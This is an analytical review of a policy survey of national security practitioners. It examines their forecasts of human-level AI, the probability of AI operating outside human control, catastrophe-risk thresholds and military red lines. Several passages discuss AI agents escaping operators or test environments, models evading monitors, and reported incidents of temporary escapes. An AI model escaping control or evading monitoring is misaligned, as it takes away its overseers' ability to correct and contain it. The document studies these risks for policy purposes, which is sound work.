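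The survey report relies more heavily on an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies online disinformation. The lab found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train AI, held 37 English-language items from a pro-Kremlin network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues overstate this finding when they present it as direct evidence for the mechanism behind all of these concerns. It is good evidence that propaganda can get into training data, and so into a model's answers. But it is weak evidence on whether AI can run an influence campaign by itself, and no evidence about forged intelligence reports.

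### Inference from open data

Eighty-seven percent of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources. For example, a system might combine shipping records, job advertisements and holiday photographs, none of them secret, to work out where a military unit is going. Only 6 percent ranked this ability among the top three threats. If the same people answered both questions, at least 81 percent of respondents agreed that AI can do this but left it out of their top three.

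In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology calls this a mismatch between seeing a capability and recognizing the risk, and suggests that a shortage of technical expertise may partly explain it. The concern has some merit, because governments protect secrets mostly by controlling individual documents, and that protection weakens if an adversary can reconstruct a secret from material that was never classified. Officials who accept that such reconstruction is possible but have not considered how it weakens that protection would be making a serious mistake.

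However, the figures do not show that respondents made it. One question was about whether AI can do something, and the other about whether that is among the three worst threats the country faces. Nearly any official would agree that foreign spies can intercept phone calls, but few would rank this above biological weapons. Respondents could choose only three threats, so someone who thought inference very dangerous but would have ranked it fourth would look the same as someone who dismissed it.

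A respondent who feared that an enemy would use inference to choose targets could have ranked adversarial misuse, which covers that case. The United States can also use inference against its rivals. On the survey's web page, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list the 87 percent under risks but describe it as AI's "top intelligence value". If drawing conclusions from open data is that valuable to American analysts, many respondents could reasonably have thought of it mainly as a benefit.

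Priorities therefore explain the low ranking better than a lack of understanding does. Missing expertise is an especially weak explanation, because 93 percent of the sample had worked on AI policy, and the comment that IST quotes in support is about the government's dependence on industry and does not mention inference. Asking people to rate the danger of inference by itself would have been a fairer test. Confusingly, the press release once refers to the inference of "classified" information, where the survey report has "sensitive". The 87 percent applies to sensitive information, much of which has never been classified.

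### China and international norms

Fifty-four percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk, and 27 percent were uncertain. Another 12 percent chose "other", and most of them argued that the effect would depend on how each country used AI, which one was ahead, and how the strategic balance developed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that "many reject a simple binary effect", but 12 percent is only about 13 people, and the ratio of nearly eight to one among those who predicted a direction is more striking.

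Respondents were much less sure what form conflict would take. When asked how AI would reshape conflict, 32 percent said they did not know, 23 percent expected new conflict between great powers, 19 percent expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15 percent expected no significant change. These answers are compatible with the ones on China, because a person can think that AI makes a dangerous relationship more dangerous and still consider a war unlikely.

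The last of these questions, on diplomatic and geopolitical risks, asked respondents to rate each risk from one ("not concerned") to five ("extremely concerned"). The averages ranged from 2.83 to 3.79. More than a third of respondents gave a five to the lack of international norms for military AI, yet nobody gave a five to any other risk, which is hard to believe.

With 111 respondents, this is very unlikely to have happened by chance. If each respondent had just a 5 percent chance of giving a certain risk the top rating, the probability that nobody would do so is 0.95 to the power of 111, or about 1 in 300, and the same thing happened for every other risk on the list. The pattern could come from a scale that stopped at four for the other items or from a mistake in processing the answers. The survey report does not explain it, and the press release repeats it as a finding.

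Until someone explains why the other risks have no ratings of five, it is uncertain whether the lack of international norms concerned respondents most. If respondents could not rate the other risks above four, or if ratings of five were lost, the averages for those risks are too low for a fair comparison. Respondents' concern about missing norms is probably real, since so many chose the highest rating, but it may not exceed their concern about the other risks. IST has invited outside researchers to work with the dataset, and the raw ratings would settle the question.

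## Forecasts of human-level AI and of losing control

Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of an AGI-like system was 2032, and their guesses were fairly close together. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but these estimates varied widely. A quarter of respondents answered 15 percent or less, and another quarter answered 75 percent or more.

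### From three years to a curve

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues turned each respondent's 10, 50 and 90 percent years for human-level AI into a forecast covering every year by using a split-normal distribution, a bell curve with a different width on each side of its center. The center is the respondent's 50 percent year. In IST's example of 2028, 2032 and 2050, the curve is narrow on the left because the 10 percent year is 4 years before the center, and wide on the right because the 90 percent year is 18 years after it. An ordinary bell curve has equal sides, so it could not describe someone who thinks human-level AI may come slightly earlier or much later than their 50 percent year.

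On a normal curve, 10 percent of the probability lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the center, and another 10 percent lies more than 1.28 above it. The natural widths are therefore:

left width = (50 percent year − 10 percent year) ÷ 1.28

right width = (90 percent year − 50 percent year) ÷ 1.28

In the example, these are about 3.1 and 14.1 years. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not give their formula, and the result depends on which version is used. In the textbook version, the two halves meet smoothly, which gives the wider side more of the probability. Only 18 percent of the example curve (4 ÷ 22) would then fall before 2032, although the respondent said 50 percent. An analyst can preserve all three answers by giving each half 50 percent, but the curve then jumps at 2032.

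The team then pooled the curves by simulation. Many times over, it picked a respondent at random and drew a year from that person's curve, drawing again if the year was before 2026. The simulation left out the 17 respondents whose years were out of order, because the team had kept only their 50 percent year.

A pooled curve will be wide if each respondent is unsure, but also if each is confident and they disagree. If half were certain of 2030 and half of 2050, the curve would have two peaks and nothing at 2040. The bell shape also gives very late dates little probability. In IST's example, it implies about a one-in-a-thousand chance that human-level AI arrives after 2075 and no chance that it never arrives, which the respondent may not believe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sensibly present the pooled curve as a complement to the respondents' answers, and the dates below come directly from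 those answers.

### Dates for human-level and superhuman AI

Sixty-three percent of respondents gave a best guess of 2032 or earlier for AGI-like systems, and 80 percent gave 2035 or earlier. These are shares of people, not probabilities. The survey report's phrase "80 percent expected it by 2035" is a little too strong, because someone whose best guess is 2035 thinks the system is just as likely to come later. The median best guess was 2032, and at most half of the guesses can fall before the median, so at least 13 percent of respondents must have named 2032.

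The median year by which respondents saw a 90 percent chance of an AGI-like system was 2040. At least half therefore saw a chance of 10 percent or more that such a system would arrive after 2040 or never. That is a modest allowance for delay, given that the survey's definition requires human-level ability in every domain.

The median date for the transition to ASI-like systems was 2038, six years after the median of 2032 for the earlier stage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report a median gap of five years between the two stages. Both figures can be right, because the median of respondents' individual gaps can differ from the gap between the two median dates.

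| Respondent | AGI-like system | ASI-like system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2038 | 8 years |
| B | 2032 | 2037 | 5 years |
| C | 2036 | 2040 | 4 years |
| Median | 2032 | 2038 | 5 years |

The median AGI date comes from respondent B and the median ASI date from respondent A, so subtracting one from the other compares two different people's forecasts. The median gap is calculated from the difference between each respondent's own two dates, so it better measures how long respondents think it will take to go from human-level to superhuman AI.

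Twenty respondents, 18 percent of the sample, said that the transition would never occur. It is unclear whether the other figures include them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that 81 percent expected the transition within ten years of AGI. This is probably 81 percent of the 91 respondents who did not say "never", which is about 74 people, or 67 percent of the sample. If it were 81 percent of all 111 respondents, or about 90 people, only one person would have expected a slower transition.

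The same problem affects the 2038 median. If the twenty "never" answers were excluded, it is the median of 91 answers. Counting them as later than any year would bring the total to 111, and the median would either stay the same or move later. The claim that "Most expect ASI-like systems to follow quickly" probably holds either way, but the survey report should have stated how it counted nearly a fifth of its respondents.

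### The probability of losing control

Eighty-seven percent of respondents (about 97 people, if everyone answered) saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the answers as clustering at both ends.

The median is a poor summary of these answers because few respondents gave answers near the middle. It is also sensitive to who responds. About 28 respondents gave answers between 33 and 75 percent. If those answers were spread evenly, they would be 1.5 percentage points apart, and adding ten very worried people to the survey would raise the median by about 7 points. Adding ten people to the AGI question would hardly move the median date, because so many best guesses were at or near 2032.

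The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) misreported this result in both its press release and the survey's web page, which say that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". The 33 percent is the median probability respondents gave, not the share of respondents who expected the scenario. If all 111 respondents had answered 33 percent, the median would be the same, but none would have thought the scenario more likely than not. The published figures imply that between a quarter and a half of respondents thought it more likely than not, because a quarter gave a probability of 75 percent or more and half gave 33 percent or more.

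In remarks at the launch that Mauro collected, Tkeshelashvili went further and said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But at least half of the respondents put the probability at 33 percent or less, and only the quarter who gave the highest probabilities could reasonably be called confident. She added that over half considered the risk of a catastrophe from loss of control to be at or above the level they found acceptable. But that question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, including one in which people stay in control and use AI to build a weapon.

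The headline of DiMolfetta's article correctly reported that dozens of current and former officials saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans losing control. Even if the 97 people who gave such estimates included every respondent without government experience, about 83 of them would be current or former officials.

### What "outside human control" means

The 33 percent figure is hard to interpret even when reported correctly, because losing control could describe very different events. It could mean that an AI agent breaks out of a test environment for an hour before an engineer shuts it down, or that humanity permanently loses the power to decide its own future.

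Researchers and legislators do not agree on what counts as loss of control either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found that they differ on how capable the AI must be and on whether people can regain control. The playbook proposes three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

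IST had its own definition of loss of control before the survey opened, in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper on warning signs. Two international reviews of AI safety research, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use narrower definitions. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 has one of the broadest.

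| Source | What counts as loss of control | Does a brief, contained escape count? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | AI that departs from its instructions, rules or intended scope, among other things | Yes |
| *AI Loss of Control Risk* | Operators can no longer prevent, limit or undo unintended outcomes | Only if they could not undo the effects |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain | No |
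| Singapore Consensus | AI outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it | No |
| Survey report | AI operating outside human control | Unclear |
| IST press release | The same, with "no way to regain it" | No |

The Senate bill's definition of loss of control could cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction, in which case the probability of loss of control within ten years would be 100 percent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes an unnamed AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date".

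A respondent with consistent views could give several different answers to a question about AI "outside human control". Suppose they think it 95 percent likely that some AI agent will escape its operators for a few hours in the next ten years, 20 percent likely that an escape will take months and great expense to end, and 2 percent likely that people will lose control permanently. Any of these numbers would be an honest answer. The clusters at the low and high ends may therefore reflect two interpretations of the question as much as two opinions about AI.

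The words "no way to regain it" would rule out most of these interpretations. If respondents were shown those words, it is alarming that half of a group of security practitioners gave at least a one-in-three chance that humans would permanently lose control of AI by 2036. If they were not, the press release presented their estimates as applying to a much graver event than the one they were asked about.

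The other answers fit the milder interpretation better. Half of respondents gave 33 percent or more for losing control, but 26 percent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe before 2050 at 10 percent or more. At least 24 percent of the sample therefore gave 33 percent or more for losing control but did not give 10 percent or more for catastrophe, though some of them may have been unsure about catastrophe. This combination is easier to explain if many respondents were thinking of escapes that people could end, although a person could also believe that humans will lose control forever and that mass death is still unlikely.

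IST's usage is also inconsistent. In the press release with the phrase "no way to regain it", Tkeshelashvili describes the summer's cybersecurity incidents as "loss of control of frontier models", although the models' escapes were temporary. IST's August 2026 post *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had already analyzed those incidents with its loss-of-control framework. In that sense of the term, loss of control had already happened when IST published the respondents' forecasts of it.

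Respondents may also have disagreed about whether gradually handing decisions to AI counts as losing control. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system gets around its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when society gradually gives up its power to decide. The Singapore Consensus also includes control that people cede passively. A respondent who fears that officials will come to approve whatever an AI system recommends might have answered 80 percent, while another with the same fear might have answered 10 percent because the officials could still legally say no.

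IST could have asked practitioners for the probability of reaching level 5 on the severity scale in its February paper, which it published while drafting the survey. The scale runs from 0 to 5. Level 1 means that worrying behavior has appeared only in research settings, and level 5 means that control mechanisms have broken down, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale. In the same paper, IST argues that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. An estimate of 10 percent or more for level 5 would be well above that threshold, but the question as reported cannot show whether 87 percent of practitioners would have given one.

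### Advance warning

Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system. Thirty-nine percent were confident that they would, 39 percent were skeptical, and only 5 percent were very confident. The split is unsurprising because the survey set no test for deciding that such a system had arrived, and people who disagree about what counts as one will also disagree about whether they would notice it approaching.

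In the foreword, Reiner and Shanahan describe a community divided over whether anyone would notice a loss of control "before it mattered". The even split on AGI concerns a different question and is not evidence about noticing a loss of control. A company might announce human-level AI months in advance, with benchmark results to prove it, and still miss signs that the system was evading its monitors. A much less capable agent could also escape control while its operators watched.

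RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* supports their underlying concern. It found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. Several respondents also wrote that the government has no process for making decisions in response to a warning, so an early signal might be of little use even if officials recognized it.

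### Whether AGI is a useful frame

Some respondents objected to the questions about AGI and ASI altogether. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call these respondents "a vocal minority" but do not say how many there were. One wrote that the terms are not "useful constructs to inform policy". Another argued that the government can improve its national security capabilities with AI without taking a view on whether AGI is likely. Others said that companies have an incentive to define AGI in ways "divorced from tooling" (the software, data and equipment that a model needs to do real work) and will keep changing the definition to attract investment.

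These are strong objections to using AGI as a trigger for policy. If a law took effect when AGI arrived, people would argue about whether it had, and the companies with the most at stake would supply much of the evidence. An intelligence agency choosing a translation system needs to know how often each one makes mistakes, not when human-level AI will arrive. Serious risks can also come before AGI, from a system that is superhuman at finding software flaws but mediocre at everything else.

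In IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues chose not to discuss loss of control in connection with AGI because scientists were still trying to agree on the term's definition and scope. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting whose participants, including two members of Congress and experts from RAND, also regarded AGI as a contested concept. They thought the risks would grow with AI's abilities rather than depend on one milestone.

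There are still good reasons to ask for forecasts. Defense planning covers decades, and an official who approves a weapons program for 2040 is making an assumption about AI, stated or not. If that official's best guess for human-level AI is 2032, a plan that assumes the AI of 2026 contradicts their own forecast. Such contradictions are easier to notice when forecasts are given as years and probabilities instead of words like "soon" and "eventually". Numerical forecasts can also be compared with those from other groups and later surveys, if the definition stays the same.

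The commercial objection applies less to the survey than to company announcements, since IST gave respondents its own definition. That definition was too vague to determine when AGI has arrived, but clear enough to distinguish people who expect rapid general progress from people who expect AI to remain a collection of specialized tools. The survey would have been more useful for policy if it had also included questions about particular abilities, such as when an AI agent could break into a well-defended network without help or do most of the work of an AI research team. People who reject the idea of AGI could answer those questions too, and observers could later check who was right.

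## Catastrophe risk compared with the risk respondents would accept

Forty percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe (more than 10 million deaths) before 2050, and 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance. Respondents thought extinction much less likely. A majority put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 50 years below 1 percent, even though that period is about twice as long as the one in the catastrophe question.

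Respondents' limits were for how much of this risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. Comparing each person's estimate with their own limit is sensible because it judges the risk by that person's standard. However, the resulting figure of 61 percent is less reliable than it appears.

### The limits respondents named

| Limit on the risk of catastrophe | Share of respondents |
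|---|---|
| Below 1 percent | 35% |
| 1 to under 5 percent | about 15% |
| 5 to under 20 percent | about 14% |
| 20 percent or more | 12% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

The second and third rows come from subtracting the published figures. The most tolerant eighth of respondents would accept at least 20 times as much risk as the most cautious third. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think this spread, together with the 24 percent who named no limit, points to disagreement about whether a numerical limit means anything. Some of the 24 percent may well reject the idea of a numerical limit, but others may accept it and not know where to set it.

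If all 111 respondents answered this question, about 84 of them named a limit on the risk they would accept. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions, so at least 28, a quarter of the sample, named a limit but gave no definite estimate of the actual risk.

Those missing estimates make the 40 percent figure ambiguous. If its base includes people who were unsure, 44 people said 5 percent or more, which is more than half of those who gave an estimate. If the base excludes them, at most 33 people said so, and the typical estimate is under 5 percent. The second reading is more likely because the survey report describes most respondents as choosing 1 to under 5 percent, and under the first reading a majority could not have chosen that range.

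### The 56 people behind the headline

| Estimate compared with limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No definite answer to one or both questions | 55 | | 50% |

The first two rows add up to the 61 percent. Across the whole sample, the share whose risk estimates were at or above their limits could range from 31 percent, if none of the 55 people who didn't give both numbers had estimates that high, to 80 percent, if all of them did. The survey can't narrow that range, because people willing to give both numbers may differ from people who aren't.

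Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report the breakdown correctly in their main findings but overstate it elsewhere. A chart title in the appendix reads "Most experts place the AI-catastrophe risk above their own acceptable threshold". Even among the 56, only 45 percent did. They repeat the mistake in their discussion of the key findings, where they write that most respondents believe the risk "right now" exceeds their threshold. "Right now" is also wrong, because the estimates were for the whole period to 2050.

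The press release from the Institute for Security and Technology cites the 61 percent figure to support its claim that respondents lacked confidence in measures to constrain AI, but neither of the two questions was about such measures. A respondent could have great confidence in them and still think the remaining risk is too high.

### When the estimate and the limit fall in the same range

Respondents chose ranges rather than exact numbers, so those who chose the same range for both questions may or may not think the risk exceeds the limit they would accept. For example, someone who chose 1 to under 5 percent for both could think the risk is 4 percent and accept only 2, or think it is 2 percent and accept up to 4. Any of the nine people in the "same range" row could be over or within their limit, so the share who think the risk exceeds their limit is between 45 and 61 percent.

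The problem is greatest in the lowest range, which includes both 0.9 percent and one in a million. If the survey offered no lower option, anyone with a limit under 1 percent could not give an estimate below that limit and so counts toward the 61 percent, even if they think an AI catastrophe is practically impossible.

The meaning of these answers also depends on how respondents understood the question, because the survey report describes them in two nearly opposite ways. The main text describes the answer as the maximum risk society should accept, while the caption on the chart of those answers describes it as the probability at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable. If a respondent chose 1 to under 5 percent, the first description implies that they would accept a risk in that range, and the second implies that they would not.

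If IST asked for the lowest unacceptable risk, respondents whose risk estimate is in the same range as their threshold already consider the risk too high, so 61 percent is the right share for people who hold that view. If it asked for the highest acceptable risk, only the 45 percent whose estimate is in a higher range are certainly over their limit. About 13 people chose a threshold of 20 percent or more. Under the first wording, they would start to object at that level, while under the second they would accept at least a one-in-five chance of 10 million deaths.

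On either reading, 25 of the 56 put the risk of catastrophe in a higher range than the limit they would accept, which is a remarkable view for national security practitioners to hold.

### What it means to be over the limit

The estimate and the limit measure slightly different risks. The estimate covers any catastrophe AI might cause, regardless of who built or used the system, while the limit is the most risk a respondent would accept in exchange for AI leadership.

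An official might accept a 5 percent risk but put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if the United States leads and 12 percent if China does. This official would count as expecting more risk than they would accept, but could still want the United States to stay ahead because the risk would be higher if China led. To know whether respondents thought pursuing leadership was worth the risk, IST would have had to ask how much they thought that pursuit raised or lowered it.

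Many respondents expect a higher risk of catastrophe than they think anyone should accept. This doesn't necessarily mean they want to slow AI development, which is consistent with their near-even split between speed and safety.

### Losing control without a catastrophe

The median estimate of the chance of losing control within ten years is 33 percent, far higher than most respondents' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050. Both sets of estimates can be right only if most losses of control would kill fewer than 10 million people.

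Suppose a respondent puts the risk of losing control at 33 percent and the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent. Even if every catastrophe began with a loss of control, only about one loss of control in 11 would lead to catastrophe (3 ÷ 33). If half of the catastrophe risk comes from people using AI as a weapon, the ratio falls to one in 22. It falls further because the catastrophe question covers a longer period, up to 2050, which leaves more time for control to fail.

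Ratios this low are plausible if AI systems escape control only briefly. A respondent who has in mind a permanent loss of control over very capable systems would need a reason to think it would so rarely lead to enormous harm.

### Compton's number

IST's idea of comparing a risk estimate with a limit came from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released enough energy to sustain itself, it might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, reported the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, did the calculations. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction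 "incredibly unlikely".

In the foreword to the survey, Reiner and Shanahan write that Compton had to put a number on the odds and then decide "with that number in hand". The evidence for a number is thin and comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959, after interviewing Compton. According to Horgan, Buck reported that Compton approved the bomb test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the figure from the same article as three in a million, nine times as high, and treats it as a limit Compton set beforehand.

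Nautilus also doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of the interview's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The date of the scare is uncertain too, since Bethe placed it in 1942, while Nautilus says Oppenheimer traveled to see Compton in July 1943.

Bethe disputed the story for years. When another physicist revived it in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". Teller and two colleagues had found no danger even with generous assumptions about how hot a bomb could get. The project's official historian explained in 1947 that, at any temperature, the air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out.

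This weakens the analogy with AI. The physicists understood the process well enough to show that the catastrophe could not happen, so they did not need a limit on acceptable risk. Nobody has a comparable argument for advanced AI, and polling experts does not provide one.

The phrase "Compton constant" is much more recent. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and FLI co-founder, had proposed it with three students as a name for the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark put that probability at 90 percent and urged AI companies to calculate their own. Five months later, the Institute for Security and Technology used the phrase when it announced the survey project. The survey's central idea is therefore linked to its sponsor as well as to Compton, though the foreword mentions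 only Compton.

Tegmark's constant is the probability of losing control of AI, but Reiner and Shanahan use the term for how policymakers weigh that risk against AI's benefits. The closest survey figure to Tegmark's 90 percent is the median of 33 percent for AI outside human control. The two are not directly comparable, because Tegmark's figure is conditional on somebody having built a superintelligent system and the survey question, as reported, is not.

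### A yardstick from nuclear power

A respondent who chose "below 1 percent" could have had a limit more than 3,000 times as high as three in a million. People who assess nuclear plants use much smaller numbers than the survey's ranges could record. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe the limits that Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, recommended for nuclear power. His recommendations, which were not regulatory rules, included a ceiling of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, about the risk of routine living, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. (The paper also gives the design target as 0.1 deaths per million people, which would be 1 in 10 million.)

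When the survey's risks are converted to a yearly risk of death per person, one falls below Starr's ceiling and the other above it. A 5 percent chance of 10 million deaths means 500,000 expected deaths. Spread over 24 years and about 8 billion people, that is a yearly risk of about 1 in 400,000 per person, far below the ceiling but well above the design target. A 1 percent chance of extinction within 50 years means a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 per person, which is twice the ceiling.

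A 5 percent chance of 10 million deaths falls within Starr's ceiling, since the calculation averages the danger over everyone alive. Few people would find that reassuring, because catastrophes are so frightening when many people die at once. Risk analysts separate individual risk, the yearly chance that one person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many. Starr's numbers limit individual risk and the survey's limit societal risk, so a government could not simply apply Starr's ceiling to AI.

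### Whether a numerical limit helps when the probabilities are guesses

People already set rough limits on risk in daily life. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, because 1 percent is a lot to risk for such a small benefit. The survey's question left respondents to decide how large the benefit would be. An official who thinks AI leadership will prevent a great-power war and one who expects it to bring slightly faster growth could therefore share the same principles and still name very different limits.

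Numbers also make it easier to see when the risk exceeds what an official would accept. This can go unnoticed for years if the official only calls the risk "serious but manageable." A government that lets development continue is accepting the risk, whatever it is, even if it refuses to name a limit. Tegmark told The Guardian that a figure agreed on by several companies would create the "political will" for international safety rules.

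Khlaaf and Myers West agree that society needs a limit to judge whether a system is safe enough, but they object to who sets it. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic institutions, and have justified lower standards by citing an arms race and "existential" risks that they consider speculative. They endorse Starr's view that a technologist in a democracy should measure the risk and leave the decision to others. Government officials have a better claim than companies to take part in that decision. But 111 respondents recruited through IST's networks have no mandate to set the limit, so their answers are at most evidence for the people who have one.

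The harder objection is that the estimates are guesses. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, and the respondents' estimates ranged from below 1 percent to above 10 percent. If the limit were 5 percent, approval would depend on which experts the government asked, and a developer who wanted permission would find one with a low estimate. People can also keep citing a number without the reasoning behind it. Newspapers were still printing Compton's estimate of one in three million 66 years after Buck's article.

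This objection is much weaker against strict limits than against loose ones. If the limit is one in a million, it makes no difference whether the true risk is 1 percent or 10, because both are at least 10,000 times too high. The question is then whether the developer can show that the risk is below the limit, which would take something like the Los Alamos argument. Until somebody found such an argument, the limit would in effect ban the most advanced systems, and officials who fear that a rival would build them first would not agree to it. Limits of 5 percent or more, which 26 percent of respondents chose, would avoid such a ban, but whether a system met them would depend on whose guess was accepted.

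Tkeshelashvili and colleagues respond to the disagreement by suggesting that some actions should be off-limits whatever the odds. They also ask which capabilities society should watch for as signs of danger. Limits on capabilities have a practical advantage because testers can check whether a model can break into a defended network, but cannot determine whether the chance of catastrophe is 4 or 6 percent. Someone still has to judge how dangerous a capability is, but they can use test results to do so.

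## Red lines and policy preferences

Respondents agreed much more about what AI should never do than about how much risk of catastrophe to accept. IST gave them a list of possible red lines to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. More than half supported each of the seven that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report.

| Red line | Support | What it would forbid | A hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% | AI ordering a nuclear strike | AI chooses the targets and the president approves the list |
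| No autonomous AI control of NC3 | 89% | AI running nuclear warning or command systems by itself | Software reroutes messages after an attack cuts a link |
| No autonomous military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70% | AI starting an attack on another country's forces | A patrol drone fires back at a foreign ship |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% | AI attacking networks without a person's approval | Defensive software disables a foreign server that is attacking a hospital |
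| No autonomous operational escalation | 65% | AI raising the level of force in a fight already under way | Air defenses switch from drones to the crewed aircraft launching them |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorization | 56% | AI killing people without a person's approval | A ship's automatic missile defense hits a crewed aircraft |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% | AI monitoring whole populations | An airport scans every traveler's face to find one terrorist |

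The survey report gives only a short label for each red line, so the third column gives the most natural reading of each label, and the hard cases are illustrations. The chart counts the people who "would propose" each red line. Someone who left one out may have been unsure about it or thought strict regulation was enough. The list's stated purpose may also have led fewer people to choose the surveillance option, because a person can think mass surveillance is wrong without seeing how banning it would prevent escalation.

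Support for the two least popular red lines was so close to half that even a random sample would not have established a majority in the wider community. Oddly, the red line on lethal autonomy drew less support than the one on cyber operations, which rarely kill anyone, even though respondents ranked lethal autonomy second among the military risks. Some respondents probably fear such weapons but want to keep the option of using them against an enemy that already uses them.

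Seventy-three percent of respondents chose cyber defense as a leading military opportunity for AI, and 67 percent chose a ban on autonomous cyber operations as a red line, so at least 40 percent must have chosen both (73 + 67 − 100). Most of them were presumably thinking of attacks on other people's networks. A ban that also covered defensive software would deny defenders much of the speed that makes AI useful to them.

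### What counts as authorization

A missile flying just above the waves may come over the horizon only 30 kilometers from a ship. At 300 meters a second it arrives 100 seconds later, and a crew facing several at once can't approve every shot. Navies therefore have guns that, once switched on, detect incoming missiles and fire at them automatically. Nobody dies when the gun hits a missile, so its ordinary use does not cross the red line on lethal autonomy. But the gun could misidentify a crewed aircraft as a missile and hit it, killing people without any human having decided to, and perhaps starting the kind of escalation that 70 percent of respondents wanted to rule out.

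If the captain authorized the shot by switching the gun on, the red line forbids almost nothing. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that hit a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", said the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. A person launched that swarm, so its strikes would count as authorized too. But if a person must approve each target, the ship cannot defend itself.

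A workable rule would have to consider what a weapon attacks, where, and for how long. The ship's gun fires at fast objects coming toward it, while the swarm hunted for people. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction. It exempts supervised systems from its senior-level reviews if they defend a crewed ship or base against incoming weapons. The red line, as IST reports it, has no such exception, and some of the 44 percent who did not choose it may have been thinking of missile defense.

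Confusion about current policy may also have affected the answers. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that Pentagon policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorize an attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says he was "simply wrong". Respondents who made the same mistake would have thought they were endorsing existing policy when they were asking for a stricter one.

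### Speed, safety and the kind of AI to build

On the trade-off between developing AI quickly and safely, 38 percent of respondents chose a balanced approach. Another 27 percent leaned toward speed and 20 percent toward safety, while 12 percent strongly prioritized safety and 2 percent strongly prioritized speed. In the foreword, Reiner and Shanahan call this a balance "already tilted toward caution". The tilt is slight, with 32 percent favoring safety and 29 percent speed, a difference of three or four people. It is more noticeable among those with strong views, of whom about 13 chose safety and two chose speed.

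IST also asked which kind of AI should be developers' priority, classifying systems by how independently they act and how wide a range of tasks they can do.

| | General purpose | Narrow purpose |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | 10% | 28% |
| Low autonomy | 28% | 22% |

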